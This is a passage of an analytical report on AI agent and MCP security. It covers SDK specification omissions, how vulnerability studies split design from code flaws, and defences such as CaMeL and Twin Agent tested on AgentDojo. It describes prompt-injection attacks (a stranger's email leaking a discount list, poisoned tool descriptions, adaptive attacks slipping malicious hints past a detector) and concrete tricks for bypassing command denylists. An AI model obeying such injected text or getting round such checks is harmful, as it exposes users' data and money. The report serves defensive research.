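But there are far more optional clauses to omit. Each of the ten SDKs had 59 mandatory clauses to implement, and together they omitted 275 out of 590, or 46.6%. They also omitted 995 out of 2,160, or 46.1%, of the clauses that Yang and colleagues call optional, of which there are 216 per SDK. The PHP figures don't quite add up, but correcting them would make little difference. On these data, developers omitted mandatory clauses about as often as optional ones, so changing SHOULD to MUST might achieve little unless someone also checked whether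 the SDKs complied.

#### What an attacker could do with an omission

Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of attack, each with an example from the Python SDK.

- *Changing a tool without notice.* Servers that support change notifications SHOULD send one when their list of tools changes. The Python SDK contains a function that sends this message, but the function that adds a tool never calls it. A malicious server could add instructions to a tool's description, and the client would pass them to the model without any sign that the description had changed.
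- *Sending a token to the wrong server.* Clients MUST NOT send a server any access token except one issued by that server's own authorization server. The Python client checked only that it had a token and that the token hadn't expired, so a token for one server could reach another.
- *Flooding with pings.* A ping is a short message that checks whether the other side is still responding. The specification says that its frequency SHOULD be configurable, but the SDK provided no way to configure it, so one side could exhaust the other with repeated pings.

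The token example is a coding defect in the SDK, because the specification already prohibited what the client did. The maintainers gave it their highest priority.

The first example is less convincing as a fault in the SDK, because the attacker controls the server and could delete the notification code even if the SDK included it. Making this recommendation a requirement would help honest servers keep their clients up to date, but it wouldn't stop an attacker. A client can protect itself by comparing each tool's description with the one its user approved, regardless of what the server announces. When Yang and colleagues reported the problem, the MCP security team agreed only that servers should treat notifications as "a best practice".

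The number of dangerous omissions is also uncertain. The third step of the analysis labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions (99.6%) exploitable, so it hardly separated dangerous omissions from harmless ones. Many of those labels must be wrong, since about 14% of the reported omissions weren't real.

Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20, giving five high priority. In public channels, the researchers didn't describe how an attacker might exploit the problem, so in most cases the maintainers were confirming only that an SDK didn't follow the specification, not that anyone could attack it.

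### When authentication is optional

An optional protection can matter much more than a missing notification. According to WorkOS (2026), authorization is still optional in the July 2026 specification. Servers that use HTTP should implement it, while STDIO servers should take their credentials from the environment (settings the operating system passes to the program).

Not every server needs a login. One that publishes train times has nothing to protect, and an STDIO server runs as a process on its user's own machine. But an HTTP server that lets anyone on the internet read a company's customer records can also conform to MCP. If the company's policy restricts those records to employees, MCP is underspecified here, as it is for SSRF.

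The developer and the operator each have to decide whether a server needs a login, and each may assume that the other has made that decision. A developer may leave out the login because the server is meant for a private network, and an operator may later make the server public. This is more dangerous if the server also lets users configure STDIO commands, because a stranger could then run programs on it.

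The MCP specification could include a conditional rule, for example that a server MUST identify its callers if its tools can read private data or change anything. Developers would still have to judge whether the condition applied. But a server that exposed customer records without a login would violate the protocol, and its developer could no longer claim to have followed the specification.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

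The revision of 28 July 2026 turned some recommendations into requirements and gave some of the protocol's former work to developers.

#### New requirements

The most important changes concern authorization. When a user logs in to an MCP server, an authorization server returns a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token. One client may use many MCP servers, each with a different authorization server. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that an attacker can exploit this by making the client attribute a response to the wrong server. The client might then send a code from a legitimate authorization server to the attacker's.

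The authorization response can include an `iss` parameter naming the server that issued it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), before clients exchange the code, they must now compare this name with the one they recorded. But authorization servers are only advised to include `iss`, and clients have nothing to compare if it is missing. According to the maintainers' post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026), clients will be expected to reject responses without `iss` in a future version.

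Clients must also store their own credentials separately for each authorization server and never use them with another one. A server may now ask the user for something, such as a confirmation, only while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this limit, and requiring it should make it harder for a server to surprise a user with an unexplained prompt.

Requests over HTTP must now name the operation and the tool in their headers, so that a gateway can allow or block them without reading the body. Servers must reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise, an attacker could name a harmless tool in the headers and call a dangerous one in the body.

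A new rule about the specification itself may matter more than any of these, given how many mandatory clauses the SDKs had omitted. A proposed addition to the standard can't become final until the maintainers' conformance tests include a matching scenario. The maintainers also use these tests to score the official SDKs. Yang and colleagues report that the maintainers invited them to contribute runnable tests to this work. The tests can show that an SDK follows a rule, but they don't cover what a product's developer does with the SDK afterwards.

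#### Duties that moved to developers

The new protocol no longer has sessions, which used to let a server connect one request to the next. In announcing the final version, the maintainers advise developers who still need this to have a tool create an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in later calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They like this arrangement because the model can see the identifier and use it with several tools. However, injected text could also cause the model to supply someone else's identifier. A valid basket number doesn't show whose basket it is, so the server's developer has to check that the caller is entitled to use it.

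Confirmations need similar care. When a server needs to ask the user a question, it now returns the question to the client, along with any information it will need later. The client sends everything back with the user's answer. In the maintainers' example, the question is whether to delete three files, and the accompanying information lists those files in an encoding that anyone can read and change. If a server relied on such a list, a malicious client could add another file after the user had agreed. The developer can prevent this by having the server sign the list and check the signature when the list comes back.

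Clients now have to subscribe to each type of change notification they want, so a client's developer must remember to request notifications about tool changes. Servers must also state how long a client may treat its copy of a tool list as current. The specification dropped pings, which removes the clause that the flooding example relied on.

The maintainers have also deprecated sampling, which let a server request generated text from the host's model. They suggest that servers connect directly to a model provider instead. A server's developer then has to pay for the model and protect another credential, and the host can no longer oversee the server's requests to the model.

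Sampling and the other features deprecated in July will keep working for at least a year. The list of key changes contains no new rule about which commands a client may start through STDIO, so developers still have to make sure outsiders can't choose those commands.

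## What share of agent vulnerabilities comes from design and what share from code?

A company choosing between code scanners and design reviews would like to know what share of agent vulnerabilities comes from design, but the published counts don't support even a rough range. McGraw's even split for software in general was an estimate made without a sample. For agents, the share depends partly on what counts as one vulnerability. The fourteen CVE identifiers in the STDIO dispute could count as fourteen vulnerabilities or as one design decision. Several research teams published much larger counts in 2026, but they sorted faults by type of weakness, by component or by where someone could stop the attack. Readers have to infer the design share, and the result varies widely with their assumptions.

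### A scan of 222 MCP servers

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) assessed 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python. The researchers chose projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and excluded clients, test suites and deliberately vulnerable examples. They scanned every server with CodeQL and Joern, two static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. A third static analysis tool, from Cisco, checked up to five files in some of the servers. A language model drafted 54 search queries for Joern, and the researchers corrected them until the queries ran without errors.

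The tools produced 15,962 findings, each with a CWE label, in 191 of the servers (86.0%). The most common were missing authorization (30.4%), exposure of sensitive information (15.9%), missing authentication (15.3%), improper authentication (7.4%) and SQL injection (6.7%). A finding is only a place where the code matches a query, and Kumar and colleagues give no false-positive rate.

MITRE and McGraw associate missing authentication with design, which would make the design share at least 15.3%. Counting missing authorization as well would raise it to 45.7%. But if programmers left out checks that their designs required, neither group would count as design flaws. Some of the findings may not be faults, since MCP makes authorization optional.

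Kumar and colleagues also assign 56.9% of the findings to a category called "Protocol", but MCP didn't necessarily cause them. The category covers 16 types of weakness, including missing authentication, weak cryptography and SSRF, all of which can arise in a server's own code. The researchers use CWE's list of the phases in which each weakness can arise, but only to count the phases and give a higher risk score to weaknesses that can arise in more of them.

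### Twenty-four vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, come closer to separating design from code. They searched the CVE database for MCP vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026 and found 119 records. Most were about other things abbreviated to MCP, such as chip packaging. After removing these, duplicates and incomplete records, they had 24 left.

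They attribute 18 of the 24 (75.0%) to insufficient input validation, four (16.7%) to inadequate access control and three (12.5%) to gaps in the protocol. The categories overlap, so the counts add up to 25.

The 12.5% may overstate the design share, which would be zero if all three of these vulnerabilities are coding defects. Two of them allow DNS rebinding, and He and colleagues blame the initial MCP specification for leaving out the necessary protections. But MCP now requires servers to check the Origin header, and if that rule already applied to the developers, they may have been at fault. The third is a text-matching pattern in the TypeScript SDK that becomes extremely slow on certain inputs, and a programmer could fix it without any rule from MCP.

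The share could also be higher, because some of the four access control failures look like design flaws. The application Dive let a link install an MCP server without adequate confirmation, and the fix was to require the user's explicit approval. Another of the four is in the chat application LibreChat, which put too few limits on running commands. The alexreed.srht.site post attributes a LibreChat flaw to Anthropic's STDIO design. If we count all four failures as design flaws, the share rises to 7 of 24, or 29.2%.

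He et al. had two researchers review 30 of the excluded records to check whether the exclusions were right, but they report no similar check on the root causes. Their sample also leaves out most architectural vulnerabilities, because they treat prompt injection as distinct from the software flaws they study.

### Two readings of OpenClaw's advisories

OpenClaw is a widely used open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 security advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and sorts them by the part of the system an attacker would target. The largest groups concerned the gateway that connects OpenClaw's components (121), the adapters for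 messaging services (119) and the engine that decides which commands may run (77).

They blame the architecture, because each component makes its own trust decisions. Their clearest example is the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a messaging service.

1. Nextcloud Talk gives each user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change.
2. An OpenClaw operator approves messages from the user whose ID is `alice`.
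3. A stranger changes their own display name to `alice`.
4. The adapter compares both the ID and the display name with the approved list, finds a match and accepts the stranger's instructions.

Twelve other advisories describe the same mistake in adapters for services such as Telegram and Discord. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen. As with SSRF in MCP servers, the repetition alone doesn't prove their case. But OpenClaw's developers had written an automated test confirming that the Telegram adapter accepted people by username. The adapter worked as they intended, which is good evidence of a design flaw, even though they could fix it by deleting a few lines.

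We can't calculate a share for the whole collection from the thirteen advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues divide the adapter advisories into groups of 13, 10 and 12, which add up to the 35 adapter advisories in their February snapshot. The April total is 119, and the later advisories could have quite different causes.

The command engine is harder to classify. It checked a command's text to decide whether the command was safe to run. For example, it banned the `--compress-program` option of the `sort` program but let through the abbreviation `--compress-prog`, which `sort` also accepts. A second attack split a command with a line break that the shell (the program that runs typed commands) removes, and a third used `busybox`, a program that can act as many others. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that a command's text is enough to identify what it will do. OpenClaw's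 maintainers fixed each one separately and kept that assumption, so another analyst could count three coding defects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied the same series of advisories a month later, when it had grown to 602. They call the weaknesses "ordinary software faults" that become dangerous because an agent has so much authority over its user's computer. They kept the 446 advisories for which they could recover the vulnerable code. The most common types were authorization bypass (77), path traversal (31), command injection (30) and SSRF (20).

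Zhang and colleagues describe all of these as implementation-level, but they use the term for any weakness an auditor can find in the code. Their categories include missing sandboxing, where nothing isolates a tool from the rest of the computer. If the design never called for isolation, that is an architectural vulnerability under the definitions used here. Taken literally, one team's general description would mean that nearly all of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities were architectural, and the other's that nearly none were, even though both teams studied largely the same advisories.

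### Studies of agent frameworks and AI components

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* collected 2,888 vulnerabilities from 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers labelled each one independently, then settled their disagreements. They found that only 41 (1.4%) were model-triggered, meaning that a model had to take part in the attack.

This low figure doesn't measure the share that comes from design either. In one of the 41, an attacker could make an agent built with the Langroid framework write a malicious expression, which the program then ran as code. The cause could be a missing check or a design that runs whatever the model writes. The same question applies to the 20 of the 41 that involve model-generated code or expressions.

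*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) analysed 409 fixed bugs in five agent frameworks and looked for both coding and architectural defects. Its analysts agreed closely on their labels, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.89. But the sample covers bugs in general, so it can't be used to estimate what share of vulnerabilities comes from design and what share from code. It also leaves out any design problem that the developers never fixed.

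### Where a risk can be stopped

In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) ask where developers can best address each risk in the OWASP MCP Top 10. They distinguish three tiers: the server, the gateway (infrastructure that oversees several servers) and the protocol.

| Tier | Risks in the OWASP MCP Top 10 |
|---|---|
| Server | Exposed tokens and secrets, excessive privileges, supply chain attacks, command injection, insufficient authentication and authorization |
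| Gateway | Lack of audit records, shadow (unapproved) servers |
| Protocol | Tool poisoning, subversion of the agent's intent, context injection and over-sharing |

To judge how far a developer can trust a protection, they ask up to four questions:

- Can a unit test (an automated test of one piece of code) prove that it works?
- Can an attacker bypass it without exploiting a bug?
- Does it work predictably inside the server but fail against threats from outside?
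- Can an attacker defeat it by rewording the attack or exploiting the model's unpredictability?

The answers produce a high, medium or low confidence rating. All three protocol risks received a low rating.

Krakauer and Schaad tested their framework on a company's file-transfer server. As they had predicted, the server reliably rejected expired access tokens. An attempt to label untrusted text failed because MCP could not carry or recognise the labels.

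The paper says that any analyst would reach the same assignments, but it doesn't report testing this with a second analyst. The four questions also don't fully determine the tier. Supply chain attacks and missing audit records both receive a medium rating, yet one belongs to the server tier and the other to the gateway tier.

Even if the assignments are right, the best place to stop an attack may not be where the fault arose. A server's developer can add a missing login whether a programmer forgot it, the designers left it out or MCP never required it. In a supply chain attack, the developer can check that a downloaded component hasn't changed since it was published, even though the malicious code came from someone else. Krakauer and Schaad class tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description) as a protocol risk partly because one server can't see another's descriptions. A client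 could check them, but their framework leaves out clients.

So the five server risks don't mean that half of MCP's problems are coding defects. Each risk also counts once in the list, however many incidents it has caused.

### Why the published counts lean towards code

#### Scanners look for patterns

Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the code behind 217 OpenClaw advisories to measure how many known vulnerabilities they would find. Semgrep found 47 and CodeQL found 30, and together they found 68 (31.3%). The test was generous, because a vulnerability counted as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it.

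The researchers then wrote rules for the kinds of mistake described in earlier OpenClaw advisories. With these rules, Semgrep found 66.8% of the 217 and CodeQL found 75.1%. Both did worse on denylists (lists of forbidden items) that were missing an entry. Even CodeQL with the new rules found only half of these across the whole collection. A scanner can't detect that an entry is missing unless it has been told what the list should contain.

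Unsafe design assumptions cause the same difficulty. In the sales team's email agent, a scanner would find that the mail tool checks the address and the credential as it should, but nothing in the code would show that a stranger might have requested the email.

A scanner can distort the count if it finds coding defects more easily than design flaws. In a hypothetical example, a set of products contains 100 of each, and a scanner finds 70 coding defects and 10 design flaws. Coding defects would make up 87.5% of the reported faults (70 of 80), although their true share is 50%.

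False alarms add to the uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues ran their new rules on the current version of OpenClaw and checked 50 of the findings, only six matched the weakness the rule described. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which scanned 14,353 MCP servers, corrects its estimates for false alarms and calls its findings risk indicators rather than verified exploits.

#### CVE records and patches leave things out

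To study a vulnerability, researchers usually need a public record of it and preferably the code that fixed it. Zhang and colleagues dropped 130 of the 602 OpenClaw advisories (21.6%) because they couldn't recover the fix. Developers may respond to a design flaw by changing their advice to users or by accepting the risk, neither of which produces a patch. The dropped advisories may therefore include a higher proportion of design flaws than the rest, although nobody can tell from the 446 that remain.

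The choice of vulnerability record also matters. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, reports that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories and more than 10 CVEs for OpenClaw in its first five months of popularity. Security vendors with other counting rules reported larger totals, and Suwansathit and colleagues had counted 470 advisories by mid-April. A researcher who used only CVEs would see a small and probably unrepresentative part of the record.

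Some CVE records describe prompt injection. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing agents, lists CVE-2026-10175 in the coding agent Aider, where an attacker can plant instructions in a project's README. Its label is "code injection", so someone who sorted vulnerabilities by label could easily count it as a coding defect.

#### Analysts can put one fault in either class

The share attributed to design can depend heavily on how an analyst counts missing logins. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes tests of 414 live MCP servers that found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. It also reports that 91.8% of the servers, or about 380, lacked OAuth, a standard method of authorization. Counting each of these as a design flaw would give more than five times as many design flaws as reportable vulnerabilities. An analyst could also count none of them, because a server may use a different kind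 of login or offer only public information.

### One set of faults with three design shares

Analysts who agree on the cause of every vulnerability can still get different shares if they count different things. In an invented example, ten products use the same toolkit, which by default lets anyone call an agent's tools without logging in. The toolkit works as its designers intended, so we can call the default a design flaw. Five other products each have an unrelated coding defect. The first ten products have 1,000 installations each, and the other five have 200 each.

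The developers of the ten products could have turned the login on, so under the CVE programme's counting rules each product gets its own identifier.

| What we count | Design flaws | Coding defects | Design share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE identifiers | 10 | 5 | 10 / (10 + 5) = 66.7% |
| Root causes | 1 | 5 | 1 / (1 + 5) = 16.7% |
| Affected installations | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 5 × 200 = 1,000 | 10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000) = 90.9% |

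All three figures are correct. The count of root causes is useful for planning repairs, since changing one default would protect all ten products. The count of installations is more useful for estimating how many customers are exposed, but it depends heavily on which products are popular. If the first ten products had 200 installations each and the other five had 1,000 each, the design share would fall to 2,000 out of 7,000, or 28.6%.

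Under a stricter definition, the share of architectural vulnerabilities would be zero in every row. Developers can use the toolkit securely, so an analyst could call its design underspecified and put it in a separate category.

The share of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities that comes from design depends on whether we count advisories or root causes. Suppose all 77 advisories for its command engine come from one unsafe design assumption, and each of the other 393 advisories is a separate coding defect. The design share is then 77 of 470, or 16.4%, by advisory, and 1 of 394, or about 0.3%, by root cause.

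These studies therefore neither confirm nor refute McGraw's even split. They are more useful for choosing between scanners and design reviews. In Zhang and colleagues' test, two popular scanners together missed more than two thirds of the OpenClaw vulnerabilities, so a company that bought only scanners would probably miss many coding defects as well as the design flaws.

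## What does changing the design achieve, and what does it cost?

Researchers can test how much a better design helps, which counts of past vulnerabilities can't show, by keeping the same model, changing the software around it and repeating the attacks. If attacks that used to succeed now fail, the old design was a necessary part of the cause. It may not have been the only part, since Zhao and colleagues also stopped an attack by keeping the tools and changing the model.

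An agent that does nothing is safe from prompt injection, so researchers also have to check how much of its job the redesigned agent can still do. Most disagreement about redesign is over how much ability the agent loses.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's idea of having one model plan and act while a different one reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how the original works.

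1. A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point it has seen no emails, web pages or files.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a value of the kind the plan asked for, such as an email address.
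4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the labels follow the data through the program.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

In one of their examples, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm". A stranger who posts in the channel can't add a step to this plan, but can post a false address for Bob. A policy that refuses recipients from untrusted sources keeps the message from being sent to a false address, but also blocks it when the address in the channel really is Bob's.

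### The forwarded discount list under CaMeL

The sales team's email agent leaked its discount list after a team member asked for a summary of the morning's mail. Under CaMeL, the privileged model might turn that request into this plan:

```
messages = list_messages(since="midnight")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", messages)
show(summary)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the stranger's message. It may follow the instruction to send the list, but it has no tool for opening files or sending mail, so it can only write something odd in the summary. The plan also has no step that opens the list or sends an email, so the attack fails even if the model follows every injected instruction. The leak therefore depended on the old design, which let the model that read the mail choose the next tool call. The designers still have to treat displaying the summary as an action, because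 an image address in it could carry other customers' messages to the attacker, as in EchoLeak.

Now suppose the team member asks the agent to answer the morning's price enquiries, using the discount list for customers who qualify. This plan has to open the list and send emails, so the attacker no longer needs to add a step and can just claim to qualify. CaMeL's protection then depends on its labels. The interpreter could mark the list as readable only by the sales team, and any reply based on it would inherit that restriction. A policy could then block the reply from being sent to anyone outside the team.

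That policy prevents the leak, but real customers are outside the team too, so it also blocks the replies the team member wanted. The agent could still reply on its own when it needs only the public catalogue. For other replies, someone would have to list in advance which customers may receive which discounts, or approve each reply.

### What CaMeL achieved on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that most tests of such designs use. It simulates a workplace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Each attack case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because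 an injection might fool it too.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without CaMeL. Attackers succeeded in 41.5% of cases without CaMeL and in none with it. The agent completed 30.9% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, down from 61.9% without it. To save computing time, the researchers allowed CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of the default ten. They cite a figure of about 35% from CaMeL's own paper.

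Other teams have also rerun CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's released code to the full benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, without attacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
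|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 30.9% of 97 | 0.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97 (50.5%) | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking only | 36 of 96 (37.5%) | 0 of 588 completed runs |

The security results agree, but the completion rates vary with the model and the setup. A better planner would complete some of the failed tasks. Of the 48 tasks that CaMeL didn't complete in Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user had asked. CaMeL's policies blocked most of the others, and a more capable model could complete those only if it found a plan that the policies allowed.

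CaMeL also makes developers do more work in advance. A normal agent can look at a tool's output and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format, which it describes as a modest, one-time job. The job may be bigger for a company whose agent uses dozens of MCP servers that other people maintain and change.

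#### How much the policies add

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, leaving only the separation between the two models. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 66 of the 96 banking tasks, up from 36, and attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs, up from none. On these figures, the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped very few additional attacks.

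The benchmark probably understates how much the policies help. In 97 of its 144 banking attack cases, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so separating the models is usually enough to block the attack. AgentDojo is also older than CaMeL. An attacker who knew how CaMeL works would try to change a value that the plan already uses, like Bob's address, which the separation alone doesn't prevent.

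In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that could run whichever tool the file named, so untrusted text was again in control, and only the policies could have stopped the attack.

### When the right action depends on untrusted text

Many requests can't be planned in full before the agent has read anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first.

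CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o with no defence completed 53.3%. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent never finished a task that an attacker could have interfered with.

A planner can prepare for some surprises by writing branches into the plan, for example "if a login page appears, log in, then continue". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports that branching plans closed a 40% gap for the model UI-TARS when the agent had three attempts at each task. Branches help only with surprises the planner can foresee, and repeated attempts are less acceptable when each one may send an email or buy something.

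Sometimes the untrusted text determines the action. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file contains the payee and the amount. If an attacker replaces the file, an agent that does exactly as the user asked will pay the attacker.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which tracks labels in a similar way. It completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded, and in both the attacker had replaced a file's contents with a payment request. Randori can make such payments because its plan may endorse a file before reading it, which allows the file's contents to decide where money goes. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but so do honest requests to act on a file. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's paper excludes this case from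 the attacks CaMeL tries to stop.

Better labels wouldn't solve the problem, because honest and forged bills arrive by the same route. A clerk would also struggle to tell them apart from the bill alone, so would check the account number against a list of known suppliers. An agent's designers can require the same check, but someone has to maintain the list.

### Recovering lost usefulness with short hints

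Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for work that an agent can't plan in advance, such as fixing software. Their test used 232 bug reports containing injected instructions to delete a file or write a secret code into a new file. An ordinary agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed the injected instructions in 97.0% of cases. When they separated the models and allowed no communication between them, the attacks never succeeded, but the agent fixed no bugs because the model that edited the code couldn't find out what was wrong with it.

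Twin Agent allows a little communication between two agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including the bug report, but can't act. The Safe Agent edits the code but can't see the report. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's work so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters. A detector blocks hints that look like injections. The design relies on Hu and colleagues' observation that attackers need fairly long messages to take over the latest models.

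This design fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and no attack succeeded. On AgentDojo, where hints could be 200 characters long, it completed 62.9% of tasks, one task more than the undefended agent, and attackers succeeded in 0.1% of cases. On the Slack tasks, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

They then attacked the bug-fixing version with knowledge of its design. They used an automated search to write malicious hints, and put text in the bug reports that made the Explore Agent copy out those hints every time. Of the 232 cases, the detector missed at least one hint in 57, and the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 (4.7%). When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks worked, so success seems to depend partly on chance, which an attacker with many targets can exploit.

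Twin Agent therefore changes the design but still relies on how a model responds to hostile text. Longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack, so its designers can use hint length to choose a point between CaMeL's strictness and an ordinary agent's openness. With short hints, it cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent. Hu and colleagues state that it has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it.

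### Treating the model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, generalises the idea behind CaMeL. Operating systems are designed without assuming that the programs they run are well behaved, and the paper argues that an agent's designers should treat its model the same way. Ordinary code outside the model, called a reference monitor, should check every action against an explicit policy, so that the agent remains secure even if the model is under attack, mistaken or pursuing the wrong goal.

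The paper proposes three mechanisms, and explains why each is hard to apply to agents.

- *Separating instructions from data.* Processors can mark areas of memory as data so that nothing in them runs as code. Language models have no equivalent, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separations that a model has merely learned.
- *Sandboxing with least privilege.* A verifiable policy limits the agent to the access its current task requires. The difficulty is translating a user's loosely worded request into such a policy.
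- *Information flow control.* Labels follow data through the system, as in CaMeL. But a model mixes everything it reads, so its output has to inherit every label in its input. Before long, everything has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

The paper also analyses eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Cursor and Devin, but it does not count how many each mechanism would have stopped. A table lists the security principles each attack violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, six violated least privilege, and three violated complete mediation, which requires every request to be checked. The accompanying text sometimes names additional principles.

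These totals are a weaker result than a count of prevented attacks. They show that data flowed where it shouldn't have, but not whether a working product could have blocked it without also blocking legitimate uses. According to the paper, its mechanisms should eliminate "a large fraction of attacks", but only after researchers solve the problems it describes. To confirm this, someone would have to rebuild the products and repeat the attacks.

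*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a test closer to that. The test inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, much like replacing the model with a script, so the outcome depends mainly on the enforcement code. In a separate comparison with Progent, another such system, no attack succeeded against either. Under attack, the *Bounded Agents* system still completed 58.8% of banking tasks and 86.7% of workplace tasks, and Progent did about as well. Enforcement outside the model evidently doesn't have to reduce task completion as much as CaMeL's does. But in that comparison Progent used policies written by hand for a benchmark whose users could read the tasks beforehand. Progent completed at most 25% of Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks.

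### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can decide once which permissions to request. An agent's task changes with every request, so a policy that suits one task may be too strict or too loose for the next. People also state their wishes in terms that code can't check. For example, a reference monitor can't enforce "Don't share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive".

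If developers ask a model to write the policy, security depends on a model again. Nikolaou and colleagues limit this risk by having the model choose from a fixed set of rule types, such as "A must happen before B". Ordinary code rejects malformed rules and translates the rest into formal logic. The model can still choose a well-formed rule that isn't what the user meant.

They also wanted rules that cover a whole plan, because CaMeL checks each tool call separately. For example, an agent that handles security alerts must obtain approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. They wrote seven such rules and, for each rule, a plan that broke it. Their system rejected all seven plans before running them, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Because they chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can naturally express, the result shows a gap in its coverage but doesn't measure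 how often real plans contain violations it would miss.

When a policy can't settle a case, the usual solution is to ask the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that people may lack the expertise or patience to judge each request, so it rejects asking them to confirm every page visit. It doesn't measure approval fatigue, but many users do turn approvals off, as the GitHub case showed. Labels that record where data came from can reduce the number of questions, because the system could ask only when untrusted text is about to influence a payment or when restricted data is about to leave.

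Strict enforcement could also make an agent more useful. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a mandatory layer, similar to an operating system, between agents and their tools. They argue that operators could grant broader access if they knew the agent could not bypass the layer. The sales team might well let its agent answer enquiries unsupervised if the agent could not disclose the discount list.

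### Attacks that change only the content

CaMeL stops a stranger from adding a step to the plan, but the quarantined model still reads the stranger's email and writes the summary. A malicious email could make the model leave out another customer's complaint or report that a large order has been cancelled. The team would then act on false information, even though the plan ran as written and every policy check passed.

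This doesn't break the sales team's security policy, which covers only which files the agent opens and where they go. It can still lead to a leak. If a team member reads in the summary that the company's accountant needs the discount list at a new address by noon, they may tell the agent to send it, which the policy permits because a team member asked.

Designers can reduce the damage by showing the source of each statement and by summarising each sender's messages separately, so that one sender's email can't alter the summary of another's, but neither step makes the content true. A better model probably helps more here, since the task is to judge what a text is meant to do.

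### New code, new coding defects

The code that enforces a redesign can itself be faulty, just as the file tool in Anthropic's filesystem server had a sound design but a faulty check. Garby and colleagues found several such problems in CaMeL's interpreter.

- When a plan inserted an untrusted value into a piece of text, the result counted as trusted. A policy that checked the text's label would then let it through.
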